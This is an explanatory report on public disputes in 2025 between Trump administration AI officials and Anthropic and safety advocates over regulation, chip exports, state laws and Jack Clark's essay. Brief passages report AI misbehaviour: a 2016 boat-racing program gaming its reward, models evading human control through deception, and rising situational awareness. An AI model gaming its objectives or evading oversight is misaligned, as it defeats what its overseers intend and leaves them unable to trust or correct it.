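# White House officials' public clashes with AI safety advocates and developers in 2025

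## The officials, the developers and the policies at issue

In 2025 President Donald Trump's advisers on artificial intelligence (AI) quarrelled publicly with Anthropic, a San Francisco company that builds some of the most capable AI models, and with the nonprofits, researchers and campaigners known as AI safety advocates, who seek rules or research to prevent severe harm from AI. David Sacks, informally the White House "AI and crypto czar", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan accused Anthropic and the advocates of spreading fear to win regulation that would favour them. The accused denied it, and some replied that the officials were serving investors.

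Much of the quarrel took place on social media and podcasts. The underlying question was whether government should put binding rules on frontier developers, the few companies (including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) that train the most capable general-purpose models.

### The officials

Sacks was chief operating officer of PayPal, then founded Yammer, a workplace messaging company that Microsoft bought in 2012 for $1.2 billion. In 2017 he set up Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm that buys stakes in young companies. He raised money for Trump's 2024 campaign; tickets to one event at his San Francisco home cost $300,000 each. That December, Trump picked him for the newly created post, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Trump Names David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2024).

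Sacks took the job as a special government employee. The law limits such employees to 130 days of government work a year but lets them keep their private jobs, and Sacks remained at Craft. He did not have to sell his holdings or disclose them publicly, but he did have to stay out of matters that could affect them. His investments, and the ethics waivers that let him work on AI despite them, later became a large part of the case against him. In September 2025 Senator Warren's office (2025) calculated that anyone who had worked every business day since the inauguration would have reached the 130-day limit on 25 July. Craft explained that Sacks split his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley, and the White House counted only the days on which he did the czar's work.

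Formally, Sacks could do little more than advise and draft. Trump's first AI order of the term, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave Sacks and the president's science and national security advisers 180 days to write an action plan. It also told them to review everything agencies had done under President Joe Biden's AI order, but left it to agency heads to suspend or rescind anything. A second order in December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), divided the work similarly. The attorney general would sue states over their AI laws, the commerce secretary would list the offending laws, and the Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard, all in consultation with Sacks. He and the science adviser would jointly draft a proposal for Congress. Neither order let him issue a rule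 himself, and his influence came from access to the president and from the number of people who had to consult him first.

Krishnan was the senior policy adviser for AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and, like Sacks, had no power to make rules. He began his career at Microsoft, where he helped found its cloud platform, and later worked at Facebook, Snapchat, Yahoo and Twitter. In 2021 he became a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture capital firms. He left in November 2024, and Nextgov's *Trump announces more tech policy team members* (2024) reported his appointment the next month. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, states that Sacks recruited him and that he contributed to the action plan and the December order on state laws.

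Michael Kratsios, the science adviser in those orders, directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, a more conventional post that requires Senate confirmation, and is also an assistant to the president. In Trump's first term he was chief technology officer and acting under secretary of defence for research. Between government jobs he was managing director at Scale AI, which supplies data for training models. Before joining the government, he was chief of staff to the investor Peter Thiel and a principal at Thiel Capital, as Axios noted in *Trump names picks for key science and AI posts* (2024).

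Vice President JD Vance had also been a venture capitalist before Ohio elected him to the Senate, first at a firm that Thiel co-founded and then at Narya Capital, which Vance helped start. Neither order gives the vice president a formal role in AI policy. He mattered because he could speak for the administration with more authority than any adviser and was close to Sacks.

All four officials had worked for investment firms, and three had ties to Thiel, one of PayPal's founders. This is weak evidence about why they held their views, since many people with no investments also dislike regulation. But it meant that when they accused a company of seeking advantage through government, critics could easily accuse them of the same.

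Neither Sacks nor Krishnan still held his 2025 post by the second half of 2026. In late March an official confirmed to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that Sacks had used up his 130 days and was no longer czar. He stayed on as co-chair, with Kratsios, of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Trump had promised him the leadership of this council, the lesser of his two original jobs, in December 2024. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) lists its first members, who include Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Taylor (2026) explained in *White House Announces PCAST Members* that the council's members are volunteers from outside government who make recommendations. Sacks also kept some of his public standing, and in September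 2026 CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still called him a "top Trump adviser on AI".

Krishnan announced in June 2026 that he would leave at the end of that month. He gave no reason, according to the Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position*. He planned to continue as an outside adviser and start his own AI policy institution, The Next Web reported in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*. Influence then spread among more officials. Sources in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* pointed to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, who they said carried on Sacks and Krishnan's approach. The chief of staff, Susie Wiles, coordinated AI policy for about eight months, until her departure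 left a "void", as The Information called it in *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*. In October, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over the AI portfolio, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*.

### Anthropic and the safety advocates

Former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was OpenAI's vice president of research until he left with a group of colleagues at the end of 2020. Anthropic's seven co-founders included his sister Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who later ran its policy work.

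Amodei gave his reasons in early 2025 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. The group had noticed that AI systems improved across a wide range of tasks when developers trained them with more computation and data, even with fairly simple methods. They had measured the trend on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train and expected it to hold at a billion dollars and beyond, which would have very large consequences for the economy and national security. Yet nobody could fully predict or control the resulting systems ("we grow them more than we build them"), and the group thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking that seriously enough.

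This explains why Anthropic both builds powerful AI and warns about it, which many people find incoherent or cynical. If the trend holds, somebody will build these systems, and a cautious company at the front has influence that a bystander lacks. For example, it can set a standard that rivals feel pressure to match. Amodei cited the responsible scaling policy, a commitment to tighten safeguards as models become more dangerous. At the level the company was then approaching, a model could let an unskilled person do work with biological weapons that would otherwise take something like a PhD in virology. He said other developers published similar policies within months. However, another strong competitor may also speed up the race, and Amodei partly conceded this weakness in the reasoning when he recalled that Anthropic had once worried about starting one.

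At the same event, Michael Froman, the council's president, put to Amodei the cynical view that the talk of mission was all marketing. Amodei answered that Anthropic had paid for years of research into the inner workings of models before that research had any commercial value. He also said it had held back its first Claude model for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure of the model's safety. Amodei chose these examples himself, but the delay still counts against the marketing theory, since Anthropic gave up the chance to be first in what became an enormous market. However, a reputation for caution is worth money to a company that sells to banks and governments, so Anthropic's early caution can't settle what drives it later.

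Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against the shareholders' financial interests. A separate trust, whose members hold no financial stake, can elect part of the board. The company still has investors and has to raise and earn billions of dollars. It was the leading example in this dispute of a safety-minded firm, meaning a frontier developer that warns publicly of severe risks and supports some binding rules on its own industry.

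The advocates were a separate and much smaller set of organisations. Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, while at high school in California, as a student campaign against the use of algorithms in the criminal courts. It was drawn into the dispute when it later backed California bills on frontier developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, led by the former congressman Brad Carson, lobbies in Washington. The Center for AI Policy described its purpose as reducing the catastrophic risks of AI. Relations with the new team were not hostile at first, and in the *CAIP Statement on Michael Kratsios and Sriram Krishnan* (2024) the center's director looked forward to working with Kratsios.

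Critics tended to lump Anthropic and the campaigners together, usually by linking both to effective altruism. This movement, which has roots among philosophers at Oxford around 2010, uses evidence and careful reasoning to decide how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Many of its early donations went to global health. Some of its members came to think that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe far larger than other problems, and donors in the movement became a large source of money for AI safety research and, more contentiously, for advocacy. Several of the movement's donors and leaders have ties to Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds safety work, led its first big investment round, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds the movement's largest grant-maker, invested early. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded that grant-maker,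 is married to Daniela Amodei and went to work at the company. Anthropic's leaders have mostly distanced themselves from the label. The shared donors and the marriage show that these people know and influence one another, but not that they act on a common plan.

### Biden's order and what replaced it

Sacks and his colleagues wanted to get rid of Biden's October 2023 executive order more than any other policy. Most of the order did not concern frontier developers. The part that did covered models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception (Federal Register, 2023). A company training such a model had to tell the government about the training and how it protected the process from attack. It also had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers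 that make up the finished system), how it guarded them, and the results of its red-team tests, in which people try to make the model do harm.

Until officials settled on a more precise definition, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it learned mainly from biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second had to report those too. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical peak, would need about twelve days to reach 10²⁶ operations. Only a handful of companies could work on that scale. The section required only reporting and did not let officials forbid a company to train or release a model.

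Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) credits the revocation to an order he signed three days later. But that order already refers to Biden's as "revoked", and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the revocation to an inauguration-day order that rescinded a batch of earlier ones. The White House justified the revocation by saying that Biden had imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control" on AI. That is strong language for a duty to report, though the order as a whole reached much further, and critics thought the reporting duty stretched its legal basis, the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for steering industry in the national defence.

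The replacement order of 23 January, which set Sacks to work on an action plan, was short and made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The word "safe" occurs in it once, in the title of Biden's order. It imposed no duties on developers. In June 2026, however, Trump signed an order that invited companies to let the government examine their most advanced models for 30 days before wider release. The scheme was voluntary, but CIO Dive called it a "striking about-face".

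Biden's administration had also set up the AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside the Commerce Department that outlasted his order. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. In June 2025 Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and complained in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". The new centre would still test models under voluntary agreements, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also resist foreign regulation of American technology. The examples of risks do not include loss of human control, which Biden's order had named as a danger.

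Opinions differed on how much the institute had really changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the survival of its core mission. By November 2026, an Associated Press report, which PBS News ran as *AP sources* (2026), was calling the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The report added that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised worries about their independence.

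### Why a developer might ask for rules, and why an official might balk

Competition is one possible reason for an AI company to ask the government to regulate it. Suppose two developers each believe that a new model needs six months of safety testing. If only one runs the tests, it loses customers to the other, so each may skip them even though both would prefer that everyone ran them. A rule that binds both removes this disadvantage. Anthropic's early delay of Claude is a fair example of it, and a company that has experienced it once has good reason to want its rivals under the same obligation.

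The other, less flattering explanation is that an established firm can gain from a rule that burdens it, provided the rule burdens newcomers more. Compliance has fixed costs, such as lawyers, auditors and people to write the reports. A hypothetical rule costing $2 million a year would equal 0.02 per cent of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion a year, but 40 per cent for a start-up that brings in $5 million. Trump made a version of this point in his December 2025 order, objecting that fifty different state regimes are hard to comply with, "particularly for start-ups". Bending regulation to serve a regulated firm or industry instead of the public is usually called regulatory capture, and someone who has spent years backing small companies against large ones will be quick to suspect it.

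A threshold like Biden's addresses much of this worry, because a company with $5 million in revenue does not train models at 10²⁶ operations. Some of the worry remains, because legislators can lower the threshold later, young companies hope to grow past it, and the firms already above it will have the most influence over the details.

A developer's motive for supporting a rule also doesn't determine whether the rule is good. A developer may sincerely fear its own technology and still ask for a rule that happens to keep rivals out, while one that cares only about its market share may ask for a rule the public badly needs. An official who proves that Anthropic stands to gain from a bill therefore hasn't shown that the bill is bad. To show that, he would have to examine which companies the bill covers, what it requires of them, and what it would cost a newcomer.

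## Disputes from February to September 2025

Three weeks after the inauguration, Vice President Vance gave a speech questioning the motives of companies that ask for safety rules. He did not mention Anthropic, but over the next seven months the company and the administration clashed over several other matters. These included how dangerous AI is, what to do about it, who would make money, and whether Anthropic was loyal enough to the president.

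### Vance's speech in Paris

Vance spoke on 11 February at the AI Action Summit, hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India. It was the third in a series of international meetings that Britain began in 2023 with a summit on AI safety. Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025).

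About seven minutes into his speech, Vance complained that friendly countries were losing their industry and reliable electricity just when AI needed both. He argued that countries would win the AI future by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". In context, he was making a claim about priorities and did not say that the dangers were imaginary.

Vance then asked his audience to consider who was demanding the most aggressive regulation, and said it was very often firms with "an incumbent advantage in the market". When such a firm asks for safety rules, he said, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the firm. This is sensible advice about any industry, but Vance gave no example of a safety rule that had protected an incumbent. His evidence that regulation hurts small firms was the cost of complying with the GDPR, the European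 Union's privacy law, which has little to do with AI safety.

The suspicion predated Anthropic's actions in 2025. As a senator, Vance told a hearing in July 2024 that he feared "preemptive overregulation" that would entrench the existing technology companies (Kahn, 2026, *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government*). Sacks had warned on his podcast in 2023 that the leading AI companies would push for rules that only they could meet.

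Vance ended by conceding that none of this meant that "all concerns about safety go out the window", but added that "focus matters". He did not say which concerns he would keep, though earlier in the speech he had described authoritarian governments that steal AI and use it for surveillance, propaganda and censorship, and had promised to stop them.

Deseret News (2025) reported that Vance also refused to sign the summit's final statement. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, had urged countries not to sign it, because it found the text vague and unambitious.

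The chief executives of the two leading AI start-ups reacted differently. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Fox News that Vance had said "a lot of things that I really liked", and praised the speech for its sense of the economic opportunity. Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity", as quoted in *France’s AI Action Summit* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He was blunter on the podcast Hard Fork, saying that people would look back in 2026 and 2027 and that some of those at the conference were "going to look like fools" (transcribed on a personal blog by Reece, 2025). He did not name Vance, and The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei urges faster EU response to AI challenges* interpreted his criticism of the summit as aimed mainly at Europe.

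The disagreement in Paris was therefore about AI risk rather than loyalty to Trump. It was mostly about how soon the risk would become serious and how much attention a government should give it. Vance also raised a suspicion about commercial interest.

### Amodei's politics and the Biden hires

The next set of grievances concerned loyalty. Before the 2024 election, Amodei had reportedly written a Facebook post that urged friends to vote for Kamala Harris and called Trump "a feudal warlord". He later deleted it. His sister Daniela donated to Harris's campaign and had worked for Hillary Clinton early in her career. The Wall Street Journal repeated the "feudal warlord" phrase in a September 2025 profile of Amodei (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration*), and Kahn still cited it in June 2026 as one reason the company had "started in a hole".

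An old insult doesn't fully explain the quarrel, because Trump had made peace with people he had treated as far worse enemies. He had threatened Mark Zuckerberg of Meta with life imprisonment if he interfered in the 2024 election. Relations improved after Zuckerberg gave $1 million to the inauguration fund and put a Trump ally on Meta's board. Amodei made no comparable gesture. In spring 2025 Anthropic took its legal work away from two large law firms, Skadden and Latham & Watkins, after they settled with Trump. According to Kahn, Amodei told staff that he would not work with firms that were giving in to an assault on the rule of law. This political stand was unrelated to AI, and it is hard to see it as anything but a dispute about loyalty.

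Anthropic also hired people who had made AI policy for Biden. Elizabeth Kelly had run the AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council. Ben Buchanan, who became an adviser to the company, was one of the main designers of the "diffusion rule", Biden's worldwide limits on the sale of advanced AI chips. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported on 30 May that officials had complained about all three at a White House meeting that spring.

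The next day Sacks discussed the subject on *All-In*, the podcast he hosts with three other investors. He first granted that AI carries real risks and that people have legitimate concerns about where it might lead. He then argued, roughly, according to the machine-made transcript in Speak AI's *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*, that effective altruists want governments to regulate access to computing power, impose safety rules and sign international agreements. He said Biden's administration had done much the same with its executive order, the diffusion rule, the AI Safety Institute and its support for international summits, and that "very, very powerful Biden staffers" now worked at Anthropic. He concluded that a single political agenda was behind all of it, which he called "global AI governance".

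The policies do resemble one another, and the charge has some substance in Buchanan's case. Anthropic hired him after he designed the chip rule, so it presumably supported the rule or at least did not object to it. The hires are weaker evidence of a partisan plan, though. The AI Safety Institute did not exist before Biden, so almost anyone who had run government tests of frontier models had done so under him. Anthropic also employed people who had worked for Republicans, and Albergotti named two of them, the legislative analyst Benjamin Merkel and the lobbyist Mary Croghan. Amodei answered the complaint in October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), writing that every major AI company hires from both parties and that Anthropic's advisory council included senior officials from Trump's first term.

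Part of the anger came from a story about the Biden years that circulated among investors. In December 2024 Marc Andreessen said he had learned that AI start-ups were "not going to be allowed to exist" because officials meant to confine the technology to a few large companies under government control. Sacks was still connecting that story to Anthropic's new staff in March 2026, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site. If officials had such a plan, it went far beyond the reporting duties that Biden's order placed on frontier developers, but someone who believed the story would naturally see the hires as a threat.

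Anthropic and the officials disagreed on policy, especially on chips, but the officials judged the dispute largely by party. The Journal's sources said Sacks took the three hires as a sign that Anthropic would not go along with his agenda.

### The moratorium on state laws

The most consequential fight of the spring was over a proposal to block state AI laws for ten years. House Republicans put it into the One Big Beautiful Bill, the budget bill that was Trump's main legislative project of the year. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) explained that the White House backed the moratorium to spare companies fifty sets of state rules. State legislators had introduced about 600 AI bills in 2024, and about 100 became law.

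Anthropic lobbied members of Congress against the moratorium, and in a June op-ed Amodei called it "too blunt". He wrote repeatedly that he would prefer one national standard to a patchwork of state laws, but he objected that the moratorium blocked the states "without offering a federal alternative". Congress had passed no such standard, and Anthropic expected very powerful systems within a few years, so the moratorium could have left the country without binding rules on frontier developers when it most needed them. Supporters could answer that a patchwork of state laws would do damage in those same years, and that Congress could still act at any time. The disagreement depended largely on how likely Congress was to act, and Amodei was more pessimistic about that than the moratorium's supporters.

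OpenAI and Google sided with the White House and pushed for the moratorium, arguing that a hodgepodge of state laws would create legal uncertainty and stifle innovation, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all train frontier models and would have faced much the same state rules, so differing views on AI risk explain their split better than commercial interest alone does, although Anthropic also had its reputation for caution to protect.

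In Washington, Anthropic's opposition to the AI provision looked like disloyalty. The title of Albergotti's article presented the company as an opponent of the president's bill, although the provision was a tiny part of it. Amodei later complained about this and said the company had respectfully disagreed with "a single proposed amendment".

In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The vote is little evidence of Anthropic's influence, because with a margin that wide the result would surely have been the same without it. Albergotti had predicted in May that the company's lobbying probably wouldn't matter much, since the measure already faced high hurdles in Congress and the courts. Nearly every Republican senator voted to remove the moratorium, which makes it hard to treat opposition to it as a sign of disloyalty.

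That May, the officials who resented the lobbying also objected to Amodei's prediction that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Vance had said the opposite in Paris, that AI "will never replace human beings", and had criticised industry leaders who talked about the fear of replacing workers. The disagreement was about an economic risk of AI, but it also embarrassed an administration that was promising workers higher wages from AI.

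### Chips, the Action Plan and the United Nations

Anthropic and the White House both wanted the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, but they disagreed about whether selling chips abroad would help.

In May the administration agreed to let Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates import hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips. Its officials argued that this would draw the Gulf states closer to the United States and crowd China out of the region. Buchanan's opposition to the deal annoyed these officials further. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, was more guarded in public. He accepted the case for building an American-led AI economy around the world, but compared the new data centres to factories that could turn out "both cars and tanks", and said the government would have to look very closely at their security.

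The sharper disagreement came in July, after the administration reversed course and allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China. Anthropic argued that the H20 would fill a gap that China could not fill for itself. The newest models do much of their computation when answering questions, not only during training, and the speed of that computation depends heavily on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of memory. Chips from the Chinese company Huawei had more raw computing power than the H20, but none matched its bandwidth, and Huawei was struggling to make enough of them. Anthropic added that Beijing would keep building its own chip industry even if the sales went ahead.

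Nvidia would gain a large market from the sales, while Anthropic would gain from a shortage of chips among its Chinese competitors. However, Anthropic had also given up revenue by refusing to sell its services to companies under Chinese control. This dispute over national security outlasted the others. In September 2026, Anthropic broke with a major technology trade group that opposed three bills to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

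The AI Action Plan, which Sacks, Kratsios and their colleagues had been drafting since January, came out in the same month as the H20 dispute. Anthropic mostly welcomed it, including its provisions for faster data centre and power permits, wider use of AI in government, and continued support for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. The company called the plan's emphasis on misuse and future risks "appropriate and excellent", and noted that many of the recommendations matched those it had sent to the White House in March.

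Anthropic also had reservations. It wanted leading developers to be required to publish their safety tests and assessments of their models' capabilities, and wrote that it "would have liked to see the report do more" about this. It still opposed any bar on state laws if the federal government failed to act, and repeated its objection to the H20 sales.

Anthropic's reservation about publishing safety tests concerned AI risk. Its praise was at least partly commercial, since cheaper power and more government customers would help any AI company. Still, the response shows that Anthropic accepted most of what the administration wanted to do. In the same month, the Defence Department awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to develop AI for national security. Anthropic's response did not win over Sacks, who posted in August that the "doomers", a dismissive word for people who think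 advanced AI may cause a catastrophe, had been wrong.

In September, Kratsios told a UN Security Council debate on AI that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over the technology or govern it globally. His objection was mainly about sovereignty, but it also bore on AI risk, because some safety advocates think that no country can manage the worst dangers alone. He was opposing the global governance agenda that Sacks had attributed in May to Anthropic, the effective altruists and Biden's former staff. He did not address anything in Anthropic's response to the Action Plan, which had asked for a single national standard.

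### The refusal over surveillance

By September the White House was keeping some distance from Amodei. It did not invite him to a dinner early that month for the heads of large technology companies, or to join the executives on Trump's state visit to Britain. The dinner alone is weak evidence, since Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk did not attend either. Anthropic, meanwhile, was backing SB 53, a California bill on the safety protocols of the largest developers and the kind of state law the moratorium would have blocked.

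On 17 September, while Anthropic was courting attention in Washington, Albergotti (2025) reported a new White House grievance against the company in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use*. Contractors for federal law-enforcement agencies had asked to use Anthropic's Claude models for tasks that included surveillance of American citizens. Anthropic refused to make an exception to its usage policy, which prohibited domestic surveillance. The policy restricted how the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could use the models. Anthropic declined to comment, so the account of the refusals comes from two unnamed senior officials.

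White House officials worried that Anthropic enforced its policy selectively, according to its politics, and that it chose vague terms so that it could interpret them broadly. One also thought the company was passing moral judgment on how law-enforcement agencies do their jobs.

The complaint about vagueness was fair, because Anthropic's policy did not define domestic surveillance in a law-enforcement context. OpenAI's policy prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which implies that an agency may use the models for monitoring that the law allows. If the FBI had a warrant to read a suspect's messages and wanted a model to sort through them, OpenAI's wording would seem to permit this, while Anthropic's would forbid it or at least leave the decision to Anthropic.

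The charge of political enforcement was less well supported. The restriction was long-standing, and the report contains no case in which Anthropic allowed one administration or agency to do what it refused another. Anthropic did make a moral judgment, but so does any company that limits what customers may do with its product.

The refusal also had practical consequences, which help explain the anger. In some cases Claude, which agencies could reach through Amazon's cloud service for government, was the only leading model cleared for top-secret work, so a contractor could not simply switch to a competitor. Albergotti contrasted this with Microsoft Excel, which an agency can buy without worrying about whether it will use it to track weapons or pencils. The comparison explains why government buyers found the restriction strange. It is less convincing as an argument that developers should have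 no say, because a model that can read and sort millions of messages makes mass surveillance much easier than a spreadsheet does.

Anthropic lost some government work by refusing, but Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* suggested that the company was positioning itself as the good guy of its industry, which could attract other customers. The dispute also concerned a risk from AI, but the risk was surveillance rather than the biological weapons or uncontrollable systems that Anthropic usually warned about. In Paris, Vance had himself condemned foreign adversaries for using AI to "surveil users", though he was talking about authoritarian states, not American police working under court supervision. OpenAI's wording accounted for that difference, while Anthropic's unqualified wording did not.

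The officials, however, saw this mainly as a question of loyalty. The White House had promoted American AI companies as patriotic assets in the competition with other countries and, Albergotti wrote, expected them to "repay that loyalty". Nobody had settled whether a developer could refuse to let the government use its model for a lawful purpose, and the same question caused Anthropic's much larger clash with the Pentagon in 2026.

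## The October 2025 exchange between David Sacks and Anthropic

Until October 2025, much of the administration's irritation with Anthropic had reached the public through unnamed officials. In the middle of that month, it became an open argument on X that lasted just over a week, until Amodei published a formal statement.

### Clark's essay

The exchange began with a speech by Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of policy, at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley. He shared the text online on 13 October. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) starts with his childhood memory of seeing shapes in his dark bedroom, taking them for creatures, and turning on the light to find a pile of clothes on a chair. Clark compared humanity in 2025 to that child, except that this time the light reveals "true creatures", by which he meant today's AI systems and those to come.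 He said that many people would rather believe AI is only a tool, and that some are spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade others of this. He thought that anyone who believed it was sure to lose, while people who accept that the creature is real at least have a chance to understand it and "tame it".

The image of AI as a creature gives the essay much of its force, but it is a poor argument. A creature has purposes of its own, so a reader who accepts the word has already accepted most of what Clark wanted to show, while Clark likens a reader who rejects it to a child who wants to go back to sleep. Clark narrowed the claim in a preamble he wrote after a discussion with the audience. He was scared because something complicated was happening inside AI systems that nobody could fully explain or predict, and his concern did not depend on whether they had some self-awareness or were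 only acting like a person.

Without the imagery, Clark's first factual claim was that AI systems had improved as developers gave them more data and computation. He had watched this happen as a technology journalist and then as an early employee of OpenAI, from an image-recognition contest in 2012 to the program that beat the world's best Go player and OpenAI's first language models. He saw no technical obstacle to further progress. The history is well documented, but the lack of obstacles was a forecast. He said the leading developers had spent tens of billions of dollars that year on the strength of it.

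He then turned to situational awareness, the extent to which a model acts as though it knows what it is and what is happening to it. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.5 the month before with a system card, a technical report on the model's abilities and behaviour. Clark wrote that the model's signs of situational awareness had "jumped", and compared this to a hammer coming off a factory line and remarking that it is a hammer. Anthropic had measured the model's behaviour, and Clark at first described only that, writing that the tool "seems to sometimes be acting as though it is aware". Two sentences later he went further, writing that he was sure the pile of clothes was coming to life.

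Clark also argued that smarter systems develop more complicated goals and behave strangely when those goals don't quite match what people want. He gave an example from 2016, when he and Amodei were at OpenAI and published a recording of a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the race, the program drove in circles, repeatedly hitting walls and setting its boat on fire, because this let it keep running over a barrel worth a lot of points. Clark saw no real difference between that boat and a language model trained to be "helpful". The example is good evidence that a badly specified goal can go wrong, but weaker evidence that the problem grows as systems get smarter. For that claim, Clark relied on "my own experience".

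His last factual claim was that AI had begun to help build its successors. He wrote that in about four years, AI had gone from being useless for AI development, to speeding up programmers slightly, to improving "bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy and agency". He said this was not yet self-improving AI, but speculated that an increasingly self-aware system that helps design the next one would eventually start to think about how it wanted to be designed. He wrote that no system did this in 2025, but that he could not rule out one doing so later.

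Clark used "optimism" in his title in an unusual sense. He called people "technology pessimists" if they think artificial general intelligence is impossible, and "optimists" if they think somebody can build it, perhaps soon. Much of his optimism was therefore a belief that the technology would work, which was also a reason for his fear. He was also hopeful about getting AI to work with and for people, but added that "success isn't certain".

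Clark's policy requests were mild. He wanted people in the field to spend less time promoting their own theories of how AI might go wrong and more time listening to labour groups, social groups and religious leaders. He also wanted the public to demand information from companies like his. He suggested that people anxious about jobs force developers to share economic data, and that people anxious about mental health or child safety force them to monitor their platforms for harm and share what they find. People worried about misaligned AI, meaning systems whose goals differ from what people intend, could force developers to publish details about it, he suggested. He did not ask for licences, government approval before release or limits on computing power, and he did not mention start-ups or state laws.

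Clark wrote that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" and that one would surely come. He thought the best course was to tell far more people what developers were worried about, ask how they felt, and base policy on the answers. Someone who already distrusted Anthropic could read this passage as a plan to frighten the public first and get regulation later. The more natural reading is that Clark wanted disclosure rules in place before a crisis, so that governments would have facts to act on when it came.

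### Sacks's two sentences

Sacks replied in writing on 14 October that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Pietsch (2025) reported both statements for Bloomberg the same day in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

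Sacks claimed in the post that Anthropic has a strategy aimed at regulatory capture, that the strategy works by spreading fear, that Anthropic is the main cause of state AI regulation, and that this regulation is hurting start-ups. Some of these claims could be true while others are false. He gave no evidence for any of them in the post, and the essay he was answering is directly relevant only to the claim about fear.

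Neil Chilson, who opposes most regulation of AI, gave the most careful defence of the first sentence in a thread. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz set out the thread and answered it in *AI #139*. Chilson thought that Anthropic's staff were "deeply sincere". But he pointed out that Anthropic wants developers to disclose what goes on in their laboratories, partly so that Congress can decide whether to do more. He expected this to end in compulsory testing before release. He argued that systems of prior approval nearly always end in capture by somebody, because companies that need the government's permission will invest in influencing it. He therefore concluded that Anthropic's strategy leads to capture even if Anthropic doesn't intend it and another company benefits.

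Mowshowitz objected to Chilson's account because people who read that a company is running a regulatory capture strategy take it to mean that the company wants to capture its regulators. He also thought the account reduced "fear-mongering" to letting Congress see accurate information that might alarm it. Chilson had a serious argument against testing requirements, and Mowshowitz granted that captured regulation is a common problem in America. But that argument was about where such a policy leads, and it did not address Sacks's accusation about what Anthropic was trying to do.

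The word "fear-mongering" is also ambiguous. It can mean spreading alarm that the speaker doesn't believe, or alarm that the evidence doesn't support, and Sacks did not specify which he meant. Because he attached the word to a "sophisticated" strategy, most people thought he was calling Clark insincere. Maxwell Zeff, a TechCrunch reporter who had been in the audience at The Curve, disagreed, writing in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (2025) that the speech felt like a genuine account of a technologist's reservations.

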